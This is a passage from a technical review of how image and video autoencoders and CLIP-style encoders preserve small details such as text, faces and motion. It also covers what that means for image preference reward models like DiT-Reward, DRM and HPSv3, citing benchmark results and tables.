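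They defined size relative to the picture. For a word, they divided the longer side of its bounding box by the number of characters and by the longer side of the picture. For a face, they divided the longer side of its box by the size of the picture. In a picture 256 pixels across, "small" text has characters of about 5 to 8 pixels, and "small" faces are about 26 to 51 pixels. They excluded text with characters below about 5 pixels and faces below about 25 as too small to show clearly. The 24-pixel face in the street example would be just small enough to exclude.

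The test pads each picture to a square, shrinks it to a chosen resolution, passes it through the autoencoder and restores its original size. PARSeq then reads each word again, and the word counts as correct only if every character matches, including its case. For faces, a recognition network turns the original and reconstructed faces into vectors. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated.

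Shrinking a picture destroys some detail by itself, so Wu and colleagues also scored pictures that they shrank and enlarged without an autoencoder. That score is the practical ceiling at each resolution.

The table gives their results at 256 pixels. SDXL, SD3.5 and FLUX.1 are image generators, and the scores are for the autoencoder each one uses. VA-VAE is an autoencoder designed to make generators easier to train. UniTok and VQGAN use discrete codes. The original picture contains 196,608 numbers.

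| Autoencoder | Numbers in the code | Small text read correctly | All text read correctly | Small-face similarity | All-face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | – | 86.1% | 93.0% | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| FLUX.1 | 16,384 | 50.7% | 75.9% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| SD3.5 | 16,384 | 36.3% | 67.0% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| UniTok | discrete | 13.5% | 44.6% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| SDXL | 4,096 | 6.9% | 34.2% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
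| VA-VAE | 8,192 | 6.9% | 37.0% | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| VQGAN | discrete | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

SDXL's autoencoder made most small text unreadable and changed small faces so much that the recognition network gave them low similarity scores with the originals. Its code has four numbers for each block of 8 by 8 pixels. A small character fits inside one block, so four numbers have to encode its shape, its colour and the background. The autoencoders of FLUX.1 and SD3.5 use 16 numbers for a block of the same size.

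A high score is good evidence that the code contains the detail, because a decoder could hardly produce the right word or the right person's face by chance. A low score is weaker evidence that the detail was lost, because the decoder may have failed to reconstruct detail that the code contains.

### When squared error favours the wrong autoencoder

Researchers usually report squared error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. With pixel values from 0 to 1,

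PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

so a higher PSNR means a more accurate copy, and each extra 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error.

On TokBench's text images at 256 pixels, VA-VAE had a PSNR of 21.94 and UniTok had 20.58, which corresponds to about 37 percent more squared error for UniTok. VA-VAE also did better on three other common measures of reconstruction quality, including two that use the features of trained networks. But UniTok preserved text better. The text-recognition model PARSeq correctly read 44.6 percent of all words in UniTok's reconstructions and 37.0 percent in VA-VAE's. On small text, PARSeq's accuracy was almost twice as high with UniTok.

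A designer building a reward model to judge lettering would therefore have chosen the wrong autoencoder by relying on PSNR. For faces, the same method would have led to the right choice, because VA-VAE had the higher similarity score. The ranking for text also depended on resolution. At 1,024 pixels, VA-VAE led on text overall, 62.8 to 49.7 percent, though UniTok was still slightly ahead on small text.

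In an exception to the usual pattern, Wu and colleagues found that autoencoders with better text scores typically also had better conventional scores. Squared error can separate a very good autoencoder from a very bad one, but it is unreliable for choosing between two of similar quality.

### Resolution, compression and training data

All three generators' autoencoders did better at higher resolutions. On small text, FLUX.1's accuracy rose from 50.7 percent at 256 pixels to 70.3 percent at 512 and 83.7 percent at 1,024. SDXL's rose from 6.9 to 16.5 to 31.4 percent at the same resolutions. Images that were only resized to 1,024 pixels scored 95.2 percent, so SDXL's autoencoder still made about two-thirds of the readable small words unreadable.

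These figures cover different sets of words at each resolution, because TokBench defines "small" so that the smallest characters are always about 5 pixels. At 1,024 pixels, the category therefore includes words that would be far too small to read at 256.

The results for faces at 1,024 pixels may be too favourable. SD3.5's similarity score for small faces reached 0.86, but most of the original photos were no larger than 1,024 pixels. Enlarging a photo spreads the same detail over more pixels, which makes the autoencoder's task easier. A generated image with real detail at that resolution could lose more of it.

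The compression factor also has a large effect. LlamaGen, an image generator with a discrete code, has one autoencoder that shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 16 and another that shrinks it by a factor of 8, which gives the code four times as many positions. Changing from 16 to 8 raised accuracy on all text from 4.3 to 29.4 percent at 256 pixels, and small-face similarity from 0.07 to 0.17.

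Adding more pictures of text to the training data helped much less. Wu and colleagues trained LlamaGen-style autoencoders on ImageNet, a large collection of object photos, with and without 230,000 additional text-rich images. The extra images raised accuracy on all text from 3.0 to 3.9 percent at a compression factor of 16, and from 26.0 to 27.5 percent at a factor of 8. Because the loss and the size of the code were unchanged, the autoencoders had little room to encode text better without encoding something else worse.

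### Better autoencoders in 2026

*RoAR-VAE* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) repeated TokBench at 256 pixels with newer autoencoders. Its scores for FLUX.1 and VA-VAE were within 1.5 percentage points of TokBench's, so the two sets of results are comparable.

Yue and colleagues' own autoencoder, RoAR-VAE, scored 69.0 percent on small text and 0.65 on small faces. The autoencoder of FLUX.2, the successor to FLUX.1, scored 67.3 percent and 0.63. Both encode a picture of this size as 32,768 numbers, twice as many as FLUX.1. Yue and colleagues trained RoAR-VAE only on ImageNet, so an autoencoder doesn't need a special collection of text to preserve text fairly well.

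This is a large improvement in under two years, and it weakens any general claim that autoencoders discard small details. Still, PARSeq misread 31 percent of the small words after RoAR-VAE's reconstruction, compared with about 14 percent after resizing alone.

Some newer autoencoders preserve text much worse because their designers aimed for easy generation instead. Yue and colleagues trained the same image generator on the codes of several autoencoders and scored the results on three tests of whether images match their prompts. With the same amount of training, the generator averaged 61.7 on VA-VAE's codes and 52.9 on FLUX.1's, although VA-VAE preserved only 7 percent of small text. The generator averaged 60.1 on the codes of VTP, which was also designed for easy generation and preserved 0.1 percent of small text. A team that chooses an autoencoder because generators learn quickly from it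 may therefore get one that preserves almost no readable small print.

Qwen (2026), an AI team at Alibaba, built a separate test for documents in May 2026 while developing Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0. The test has about 3,000 crops of pages in English and Chinese, each 256 pixels across and densely filled with text. English characters are about 10 pixels in size and Chinese characters about 16. A text-recognition program reads each crop before and after reconstruction, and the score for a crop is

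1 − (edits needed to turn one reading into the other) / (length of the longer reading)

An edit adds, removes or replaces one character. If "orange" becomes "orango", the score falls from 1 to 0.83, while PSNR drops by less than half a decibel. TokBench would count the whole word as wrong, so the two tests' percentages aren't comparable.

The table shows the range of scores that Qwen found among the VAEs it tested at each compression factor.

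| Compression factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 (Wan2.1) | 0.95 (FLUX.1) |
| 16 | 0.15 (Cosmos) | 0.96 (Qwen, 128 numbers per position) |
| 32 | 0.07 (DC-AE) | 0.86 (Qwen, 192 numbers per position) |

The compression factor alone is a poor guide to the length of the code, because a coarse grid can have many numbers at each position. Qwen's best autoencoder has a quarter as many positions as FLUX.1's but eight times as many numbers at each, so its code is twice as long.

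The total length of the code doesn't reliably predict how well text survives either. Three of the autoencoders in Qwen's test have a compression factor of 16 and store 64 numbers per position, but VTP scored 0.42, Step-Video 0.88 and Qwen's own 0.92. Qwen also tested an autoencoder built on DINOv2, an encoder trained without pixel reconstruction. Its code has as many numbers as the picture, yet it scored only 0.04. The decoder may be partly responsible, but the result suggests that replacing reconstruction with another kind of training can make the loss of text worse.

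Qwen attributes much of its success to training data, including billions of images and artificial pages with characters 5 to 20 pixels in size. The small benefit TokBench found from extra text doesn't rule this out, because Qwen's codes had more room for what the network learned to store. But Qwen changed the network's design as well as the data, so its results don't isolate the effect of either. It also trained on academic papers, slides and other documents much like those in its test.

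In Qwen's test, too, an autoencoder with a higher PSNR did worse on text. HunyuanImage-3.0 had a PSNR of 22.66 and a text score of 0.78, while Wan2.2 had a PSNR of 21.67 and a text score of 0.83.

In selected examples from *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (November 2026), two autoencoders still altered small characters and digits when reconstructing forms, a book page, signs and packaging.

### Machines did the scoring

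A closer look at *VTBench* (Lin, Geng and colleagues, 2025) shows that text-recognition programs make their own mistakes. *VTBench* tested autoencoders on 100 movie posters and on 100 abstracts of academic papers in each of English, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Korean. It used Gemma 3, a model trained on images and text, to read each picture before and after reconstruction. Continuous codes preserved text better than discrete ones, but many of the discrete autoencoders worked at 256 or 512 pixels, while the continuous ones worked at 1,024.

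At 1,024 pixels, FLUX.1's character error rate was 0.2 percent on the English abstracts and 12 percent on the Chinese ones. Most of that 12 percent may come from Gemma 3, the model used to read the text, rather than from damage by the autoencoder. FLUX.1's copies of the non-English abstracts had an average PSNR of 51.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. People would be unlikely to see a difference that small, so Gemma 3 was probably reading nearly identical images differently.

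The results for movie posters are similar. FLUX.1 had a higher PSNR than SD3.5, 44.4 against 38.9, but Gemma 3's error rate was 5.2 percent with FLUX.1 and 0.02 percent with SD3.5. Lin and colleagues found similar overall trends with other text-recognition systems, so the large gaps between good and bad autoencoders are probably real, though small ones may not be.

TokBench has less of this problem, because it kept only words that PARSeq could read in the original and reported a ceiling for resizing. Its face score, however, relies on a face-recognition network, which learns to recognise a person despite changes in expression, lighting and image quality. The network may therefore give a high score to a face whose smile has become a grimace, and a low score to an attractive, natural face that belongs to the wrong person.

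That matters because a reward model rarely has to identify the person in a generated picture. In the street example, it has to distinguish an intact face from a smeared one. TokBench used real photos of normal faces, so it did not test whether malformed faces get different codes. SDXL's autoencoder could change the identity of every small face and still encode intact and smeared faces differently enough for a reward model to tell them apart. Its low similarity score makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

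The main gap is therefore human judgement, because none of the four teams reports an experiment in which people compared originals with reconstructions and said which differences they could see or would care about. Wu and colleagues show example crops in which people's assessments agree with the text and face scores rather than with PSNR, but they don't describe a study with a panel of participants. Lin's, Qwen's and Yue's teams also used automated tests. An experiment more relevant to reward models would take pairs of pictures for which people have a clear favourite, reconstruct both, and check whether new judges still choose the same one.

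### How compression along time can blur movement

A video autoencoder usually compresses time as well as height and width. If it compresses time by a factor of 4, each time step of the code describes four frames. At 24 frames a second, four frames last a sixth of a second, about as long as a quick blink.

Suppose a pixel on an eyelid is bright (1) in the one frame where the eye is closed and dark (0) in the other three. If the code records that a blink happened but not in which frame, the decoder has three simple options:

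| Decoder's output | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Draw the blink in a frame chosen at random | 0.375 |
| Leave out the blink | 0.25 |
| Draw a value of 0.25 in all four frames | 0.1875 |

Training for low squared error favours the last option, which replaces a crisp blink with a faint shadow over all four frames. The same averaging blurs a face when the code doesn't specify its features. Encoding the blink properly would reduce the error very little. If the eyelids cover 64 pixels of a 512-by-512 picture and the blink affects four frames of a five-second clip, it involves about eight millionths of the clip's pixels.

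Lip movements are at similar risk, because the mouth changes shape several times a second during speech. Small jerks, where an object jumps a pixel or two out of place for a single frame, are too. Flicker could disappear completely, because averaging slightly brighter and slightly darker frames that alternate produces a steady copy. A reward model that takes such a code as input would give the flickering clip the same score as a steady one.

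A video autoencoder can compress along time without averaging frames together. Neighbouring frames are usually almost identical, so a code with enough numbers at each position can store one frame and the small changes to it. Wu and colleagues note that early autoencoders that compressed along time had too few numbers per position and gave blurry, unstable results. Systems that encoded each frame separately often gave jittery results, which would add flicker that wasn't in the original.

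TokBench also includes 403 video clips, most of which are three seconds long and contain faces. The table shows results for videos whose shorter side is 256 pixels. The compression factors are for time, height and width.

| Autoencoder | Compression factors | Small text read correctly | Small-face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (resizing only) | 1 × 1 × 1 | 76.1% | 0.81 |
| HunyuanVideo | 4 × 8 × 8 | 26.9% | 0.60 |
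| CogVideoX | 4 × 8 × 8 | 24.8% | 0.58 |
| Cosmos | 4 × 8 × 8 | 5.8% | 0.47 |
| Step-Video | 8 × 16 × 16 | 17.4% | 0.48 |
| Cosmos | 8 × 16 × 16 | 0.5% | 0.21 |

The best video autoencoders lost most of the small text but preserved faces better. Wu and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders saw many faces in training. Cosmos did much worse with stronger compression, but its two versions differ in both spatial and temporal compression, so comparing them doesn't show how much damage temporal compression causes.

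These scores also barely measure movement, because the test evaluates each frame separately and averages the results. A face-recognition network should identify the same person whether the eyes are open, half-closed or closed, so a blurred blink would barely lower the score. Swapping two similar frames would hardly change the score either, although viewers might notice a jerk.

There is little direct evidence that video autoencoders lose small movements. The averaging argument gives a reason to expect this loss, but TokBench does not measure whether compression preserves blinks, lip movements or jerks.

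### Video scores that overlook motion

Researchers have studied a related problem in the scores they use to evaluate video generators. The usual score, Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones. A trained network called I3D turns every video into a list of features. The score then measures how far apart the two sets of features are:

FVD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

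Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the real and generated videos, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are covariance matrices that describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better. If I3D's features barely respond to a kind of movement, the score will barely reflect it.

Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues tested this in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) by damaging real videos in two ways. In one version, they warped or blurred every frame of a clip identically, which left the movement smooth. In the other, they chose a new distortion of the same strength for each frame, which made the clip flicker. A score for individual frames differed by about 1 percent or less between the versions. FVD should have been much higher for the flickering clips, but it was only 14 to 18 percent higher on four of the six datasets and 3.6 percent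 higher on a set of face videos. It was 36 percent higher on time-lapse videos of the sky.

They also showed that a generator could get a good FVD without any movement. They generated 16,384 videos with each of several models, froze every video on its first frame, and selected 2,048 of the frozen videos to minimize FVD. This selection cut their FVD by 32 to 55 percent. For the DIGAN generator trained on videos of the sky, the selected frozen videos scored 116, which was better than the 157 for its ordinary moving videos.

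Ge and colleagues attribute the problem to I3D's training. The model was trained to classify actions in labelled videos, which it can often do from a single frame. For instance, it can recognise "playing saxophone" just by detecting a saxophone.

Features from VideoMAE-v2, a masked autoencoder for video, gave better results. Making the warping flicker raised the score based on these features five times as much as it raised the standard FVD. With a version further trained on labelled videos where movement distinguishes the actions, selecting frozen clips lowered the score by only 5 to 13 percent. The frozen DIGAN clips scored 363 with this version, far worse than the 175 for the moving ones.

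Two other networks help to explain the difference. They had similar designs and learned from the same videos, but one was trained by reconstruction and the other only from labels. The reconstruction-trained network's features were much more sensitive to flicker, so Ge and colleagues concluded that the training objective mattered most.

This finding is evidence against any general claim that reconstruction discards motion. A network has to infer where objects are moving to fill in the missing part of a moving scene. But a masked autoencoder's features don't have to be as compact as the codes in a video generator's VAE, so the result doesn't show that those codes preserve blinks or small jerks.

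Lee and Kim (2026) examined the same bias in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* by dividing the distance among directions in the feature space. They found the ten directions that responded most to distorted appearance and the ten that responded most to added flicker, then measured how much of a flickering set's distance from real videos lay along each group. The groups overlap, so the shares can total more than 100 percent. For motion blur with I3D's features, 66 percent lay along the appearance directions and 27 percent along the flicker directions. With VideoMAE-v2's features, the shares were 18 and 61 percent.

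The difference was smaller for videos from ModelScope, a real text-to-video generator. With I3D's features, 29 percent of the distance lay along the appearance directions for motion blur and 15 percent along the flicker directions. With VideoMAE-v2's features, just under 10 percent lay along each. For warping, the appearance directions still had the larger share with both networks. A larger share for flicker means the score responds more to flicker, but that response may not match how much flicker bothers people.

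## Reconstruction and contrastive encoders compared as bases for image preference models

In Ge and colleagues' video tests, swapping the network that supplied the features changed which flaws affected the score. The choice of network also matters for image reward models, most of which start from CLIP or one of its relatives rather than a VAE's code. These encoders learn by matching images with captions, and they can also lose information about a passer-by's face, though for a different reason than a VAE does.

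### What a contrastive loss rewards

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text. Each produces a code of fixed length 1, and the similarity s between an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their codes. Training works on batches of images with their captions. For image i, the loss is

loss = − log [ exp(s(i, i) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j) / τ) ]

where s(i, j) is the similarity between image i and caption j, the sum runs over every caption in the batch, and τ is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct caption. A second term does the same in the other direction, finding the right image for each caption.

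Suppose a batch has four captions, "a crowd crossing a city street", "a dog on a beach", "a bowl of soup" and "a red tractor". The crowd picture has a magnified similarity of 8 with its own caption and 2 with each of the others. The correct caption then gets a probability of 99.3 percent, and the loss is 0.007. An encoder can reach this loss by detecting only people and a road.

Distorting one face in the crowd doesn't change how well the word "crowd" or any of the three wrong captions fits the picture, so encoding the distortion can't lower the loss. It would raise the loss slightly, from 0.007 to 0.010, because the code has a fixed length. Using a tenth of its squared length for something unrelated to any caption shrinks every similarity by about 5 percent.

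Leaving out a face always increases an autoencoder's loss, even if only by the 0.000044 in the street example, but it increases a contrastive encoder's loss only when a caption depends on the face.

Adding one picture to the batch can make the contrastive loss depend on whether the encoder represents a distorted face. Suppose the new picture shows a similar street and has the caption "a crowd crossing a city street, one face badly distorted". An encoder that doesn't encode the distortion can't distinguish the two pictures, so it gives the correct caption a probability of about 50 percent and the loss rises to 0.69. Encoding the face reduces the loss to almost zero. But this requires a caption that mentions the flaw and a similar picture without the flaw in the same batch. People rarely write such captions, and two images generated from one prompt would normally share that prompt as their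 caption.

A feature's size in the image has much less influence on what a contrastive encoder learns than on what an autoencoder learns. If captions often mention a red hat, encoding the hat helps match images to captions even when it covers very few pixels. Contrastive training also doesn't require the encoder to record the exact brightness of the sky, which takes up much of an autoencoder's capacity.

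When the matching items are two altered views of one image, the loss favours features that the views share and other images lack. A random crop will often cut out the passer-by, and if blurring is one of the alterations, the encoder learns to ignore sharpness. A single easy cue can be enough to identify the match, as the on-screen clock was in Boxing.

An encoder can keep details that its training loss doesn't reward, especially when its output is large. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a picture survives in SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP. For a 224-by-224 picture, SigLIP's last layer produces 150,528 numbers, as many as the picture has pixel values. They froze the encoder and trained a decoder on 115,000 photos to rebuild the pictures from those numbers. The reconstructions had small, local distortions.

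Allakhverdov and colleagues got significantly better copies of images from SigLIP2 than from SigLIP, which has the same architecture, at all four resolutions they tried. SigLIP2's training adds captioning, self-distillation (learning to match the outputs of another version of the network) and predicting masked content to the contrastive loss. They attribute the improvement to these extra tasks, although SigLIP2 also learned from multilingual captions and SigLIP only from English ones. They judged each copy by how similar its CLIP or SigLIP2 code was to the original's, so a ruined face that those encoders overlook would barely have affected the result.

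### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

The best-known evidence of what CLIP misses comes from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024). Tong and colleagues searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, encodes differently (below 0.6). They call these CLIP-blind pairs. In one, a dog faces left in the first picture and right in the second.

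Each of the 150 image pairs came with two simple questions, and people answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly. Vision-language models got credit for a pair only if they answered both questions correctly, which random guessing would achieve 25 percent of the time. Every model tested except GPT-4V and Gemini did worse than random guessing, and those two were still far behind people.

Tong and colleagues then sorted the differences into nine kinds, including direction, number, text, viewpoint, and state or condition. They collected 15 pairs of each kind and tested whether a range of CLIP-style models could match two short descriptions to the two pictures in each pair. OpenAI's original large model matched 19.3 percent of pairs correctly, including only one of the 15 that differed in text. The best model, with 986 million parameters, reached 39.3 percent, while one with 5 billion reached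 33.3 percent. Giving two of the models larger pictures slightly lowered their scores.

Larger models and more training data helped with only two kinds of difference, colour and condition. The improvement on condition is mildly encouraging for the street example, since a smeared face is a difference in condition. The best model got 73.3 percent of the condition pairs right.

These scores don't show that the missing details are absent from the code. Two codes of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart, and a reward model trained on comparisons could learn to use that gap. The original model was also bound to do badly, because the search selected pairs to which it gave similar codes.

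A more important limitation here is that the search for CLIP-blind pairs finds only images whose DINOv2 embeddings have a cosine similarity below 0.6. One smeared face in a street scene would be unlikely to lower the similarity that far. The pairs therefore mostly contain conspicuous differences that CLIP misses, so they can't be used to judge how it handles small ones.

Developers have since tried to fix CLIP by changing the captions it trains on. *MulCLIP* (2025) describes a shift towards long, detailed captions, including some that describe individual regions of a picture, and one recent model also trains on millions of deliberately similar wrong captions. These changes supply captions that depend on the detail, which the crowd example lacked.

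*Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) combines CLIP with a diffusion model that reconstructs the image, and reports improvements on the nine kinds of difference for all six CLIP models tested. If adding reconstruction to a contrastive encoder recovers visual detail, pixel-based training must supply something that captions don't.

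The size of these improvements is hard to judge because, as *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) notes, there are 15 pairs of each kind, so a single pair moves the score by 6.67 points. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) finds that even recent versions of CLIP, which perceive detail better, still favour the centre of the picture. They may therefore still give little attention to a passer-by near the edge of the frame.

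### The standard image reward models

PickScore and HPSv2 are CLIP models fine-tuned on human comparisons of images. Their score is essentially the similarity between the image's embedding and the prompt's, and fine-tuning adjusts the encoders so that preferred images score higher. ImageReward works similarly but starts from BLIP, which was trained to caption images as well as match them with text. HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters.

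*DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference models built on vision-language models are weakened by their image encoders. These are typically CLIP-style encoders, and training on captions favours what a picture contains over how well the picture depicts it. *DRM* and *DiT-Reward* (Yang and colleagues) instead use a pretrained image generator to process a VAE's encoding of the image.

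The table gives Yang and colleagues' figures for how often each model picked the human favourite on four tests. ImageReward and PickScore are names of both models and tests, while HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the tests associated with the models HPSv2 and HPSv3.

| Reward model | Reads the picture through | ImageReward | PickScore | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | CLIP | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
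| Aesthetic Score Predictor | Frozen CLIP | 57.4% | 56.8% | 76.8% | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | Vision-language model | 66.8% | 65.1% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| DiT-Reward, frozen generator | VAE and generator | 57.5% | 60.9% | 78.0% | 72.3% |
| DiT-Reward, fine-tuned generator | VAE and generator | 67.0% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 77.6% |

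Plain CLIP does no better than guessing on HPDv3, so how well a picture matches its prompt is evidently a poor predictor of which picture people will choose there. The Aesthetic Score Predictor, a small network that works on frozen CLIP features and ignores the prompt, beats plain CLIP by more than 11 points on both HPDv2 and HPDv3. CLIP's features must therefore contain a good deal of information about how a picture looks, even though training on caption matching does little to encourage this.

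### Reward models that start from a VAE's code

DiT-Reward scores images using the network from the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. A frozen VAE encodes the image as a latent, and DiT-Reward adds a little noise to it because the network was trained only on noisy latents. The noisy latent and the prompt then pass through the network's 38 layers. DiT-Reward takes features from four of these layers, averages each layer's features over the image, and feeds the averages to a small network that computes the score.

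Yang and colleagues trained it on the same mixture of comparisons as HPSv3. With fine-tuning, it scored 85.6 percent on HPDv2 and 77.6 percent on HPDv3, compared with 85.4 and 76.9 percent for HPSv3. The gap on HPDv2 is small enough to call a tie. Which model leads on the PickScore test depends on which figure for HPSv3 is right. Yang and colleagues measured 65.1 percent when they retested HPSv3, but *DRM* lists 72.8 percent, which would put HPSv3 well ahead.

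All of DiT-Reward's information about an image passes through a VAE, yet it predicts human choices as well as a leading model that starts from pixels. Even a tie is a serious problem for a strong version of the claim that reconstruction discards what people care about.

The frozen generator's results were more mixed. It scored within half a point of plain CLIP on the ImageReward and PickScore tests, but beat it by 12.9 points on HPDv2 and 23.7 on HPDv3. The comparison favours the frozen generator, which had a small scoring network trained on human comparisons, while plain CLIP had no preference training. None of these papers reports results for frozen CLIP features with the same scoring network trained on the same human comparisons.

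Accuracy also depends on which of the generator's layers supplies the features. When Yang and colleagues trained a scoring network on one frozen layer at a time, accuracy on HPDv3 was 58.7 percent at the first layer and 72.0 percent at layer 24, then fell in the last layers. The generator's network can't add information about the picture that the VAE's code lacks, but it can combine the code with the prompt and rearrange it into features that a small network can use. This seems to account for most of the 13-point gain.

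DRM tests this more directly. It removes the last three layers of the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and fine-tunes all the remaining layers on 1.4 million comparisons. It also trains the same network from random weights.

| Starting weights | Passes through the data | Picture width | ImageReward | PickScore | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 256 pixels | 52.4% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 59.3% |
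| Random | 3 | 256 pixels | 53.7% | 59.0% | 70.1% | 63.0% |
| Pretrained generator | 1 | 256 pixels | 62.9% | 72.1% | 80.1% | 71.9% |
| Pretrained generator | 1 | 512 pixels | 64.1% | 73.4% | 82.2% | 74.0% |

At 256 pixels, all the versions received the same VAE codes. The network that started from random weights scored 9 to 13 points lower after three passes through the data than the pretrained network did after one. So 1.4 million comparisons weren't enough for a network to learn to interpret a VAE's codes from scratch. A designer who trained a new network on the codes and got poor results could easily conclude that they lacked the necessary information, even though it was there and only hard to extract.

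Zhang and colleagues claim that DRM outperforms a vision-language model of the same size, and their results support this. On HPDv3, DRM scored 74.0 percent at 512 pixels, compared with 66.3 percent for the 2-billion-parameter HPSv3. The 7-billion-parameter HPSv3 still outscored DRM on every test except PickScore. DRM's task was harder, because it also learned to score unfinished images at every noise level.

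*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* keeps the generator's network frozen and adds 32 trainable lists of numbers, called registers, that collect information from the generator's layers without changing them. The registers were trained on rankings from existing reward models, not on human choices, so they can inherit those models' mistakes. On four tests of human choices, using codes that were 80 percent noise, the best version averaged 68.3 percent. HPSv3 averaged 74.8 percent on the same tests with clean pictures. A simpler way of reading the same frozen features, without the registers, averaged 64.3 percent, which is another sign that the reading method can miss information the code contains.

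The same comparison included older reward models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which averaged 56.4 and 58.0 percent. Their VAEs store four numbers per position, a quarter as many as Stable Diffusion 3's VAE. The older models also had weaker generators and different training, so these scores can't show whether the shorter codes hurt performance.

All of these systems rely on a diffusion network. In *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead use a small six-layer transformer that reads the VAE's code directly as their image reward model. Its task is easier because it only has to recognise whether a picture has a named attribute, such as the look of an oil painting. They labelled about 60,000 real pictures for three attributes, trained a reward model for each, and used it to adjust an image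 generator. Separate networks that read pixels then measured how strongly the attribute appeared, on a percentile scale.

| Attribute | Before | After training on examples only | After training with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil painting | 51.3 | 60.6 | 76.1 |
| Faded vintage look | 50.7 | 56.9 | 74.4 |
| Muscular body | 51.8 | 50.5 | 62.9 |

The two attributes that affect the whole picture improved by about 24 points each and the local one by 11. The variance argument would predict this, but a simpler explanation is that the local attribute may just be harder to teach, since training the generator on examples of muscular people without a reward model didn't help either. Weng and colleagues describe it as more demanding because it involves a local detail of a person's appearance. Their results show that a small network can learn colour and texture from a VAE's code without millions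 of comparisons, but they don't show whether it could learn people's overall preferences the same way.

### Why high accuracy leaves small details open

DiT-Reward and DRM show that a VAE's code is not generally a poor basis for predicting preferences. They are much weaker evidence about the street picture, partly because their VAE is a favourable case. It stores 16 numbers per position, and in TokBench it preserved text and faces far better than SDXL's VAE, which stores four. Latent-diffusion autoencoders are also usually trained on more than pixel error, which may preserve some details that squared error alone would lose.

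The tests are a bigger problem. Suppose 2 percent of the pairs in a test depend on a small detail like a face. A reward model that got all of those pairs right and then lost the ability to detect the detail would drop to 50 percent on them, and its overall accuracy would fall by one point. That is more than the gap between DiT-Reward and HPSv3 on HPDv3, and no one could tell the cause from the average.

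An experiment in *DRM* suggests how little these tests depend on fine detail. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the HPSv3 test set as they added noise to the codes:

| Noise step (out of 1,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0% |
| 500 | 73.0% |
| 750 | 65.1% |

At step 500, the input is an equal mix of code and noise. Large features survive because the noise averages out over many positions. Averaging cuts the noise by a factor of about 45 for a feature that covers 2,000 positions, but by a factor of 3 for a face that covers nine. This noise should therefore hide much of the fine detail in a small face and leave the composition and colours almost untouched. Yet it lowered DRM's score by only one percentage point.

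Either few pairs in the test depend on fine detail, or DRM was already getting most of those pairs wrong. In both cases, the 74 percent mainly measures how well DRM judges larger features. The registers' results also fit this reading, since one version still picked the human favourite in 70.0 percent of HPDv3 pairs with codes that were 80 percent noise.

If so few choices depend on small details, perhaps people don't care about them much, and a reward model that misses them may be good enough for choosing between the outputs of a weak generator and a strong one. This argument is less convincing for two pictures from the same good generator, where composition and colour are often equally good and a malformed face may be the main difference left. Shen and colleagues' retouching study is consistent with this, since repairs to small regions decided most choices.

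Average accuracy also doesn't show how the models differ in what they have learned. Yang and colleagues used each reward model to train the same generator. AI judges rated the pictures higher for realism and detail when the generator was trained with DiT-Reward, and slightly higher for matching the prompt when it was trained with HPSv3. This is roughly what one would expect from the reward models' backbones.

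### Which encoders agree with people?

Another approach is to compare encoders with human judgements directly, without a reward model. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) did this on a large scale in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. More than 1,000 people judged whether single images were real or generated, giving 207,000 answers about images from 41 generators. Stein and colleagues measured each generator's realism by how often people mistook its images for real ones.

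They then calculated the Fréchet distance between real and generated images using features from several encoders. With the usual encoder, Inception, which was trained on labelled photos, the distances matched human judgements poorly on every image set except one of very small pictures. The distances matched much better with a large CLIP model, DINOv2 or a masked autoencoder.

The masked autoencoder learned only by reconstructing pixels, so its success is evidence that such training doesn't generally discard what makes a picture look real. This evidence is limited because the autoencoder's features aren't a short code and the study ranked whole generators rather than individual images. A generator that smears small faces may well make other mistakes, and an encoder that detects only those would still rank it correctly.

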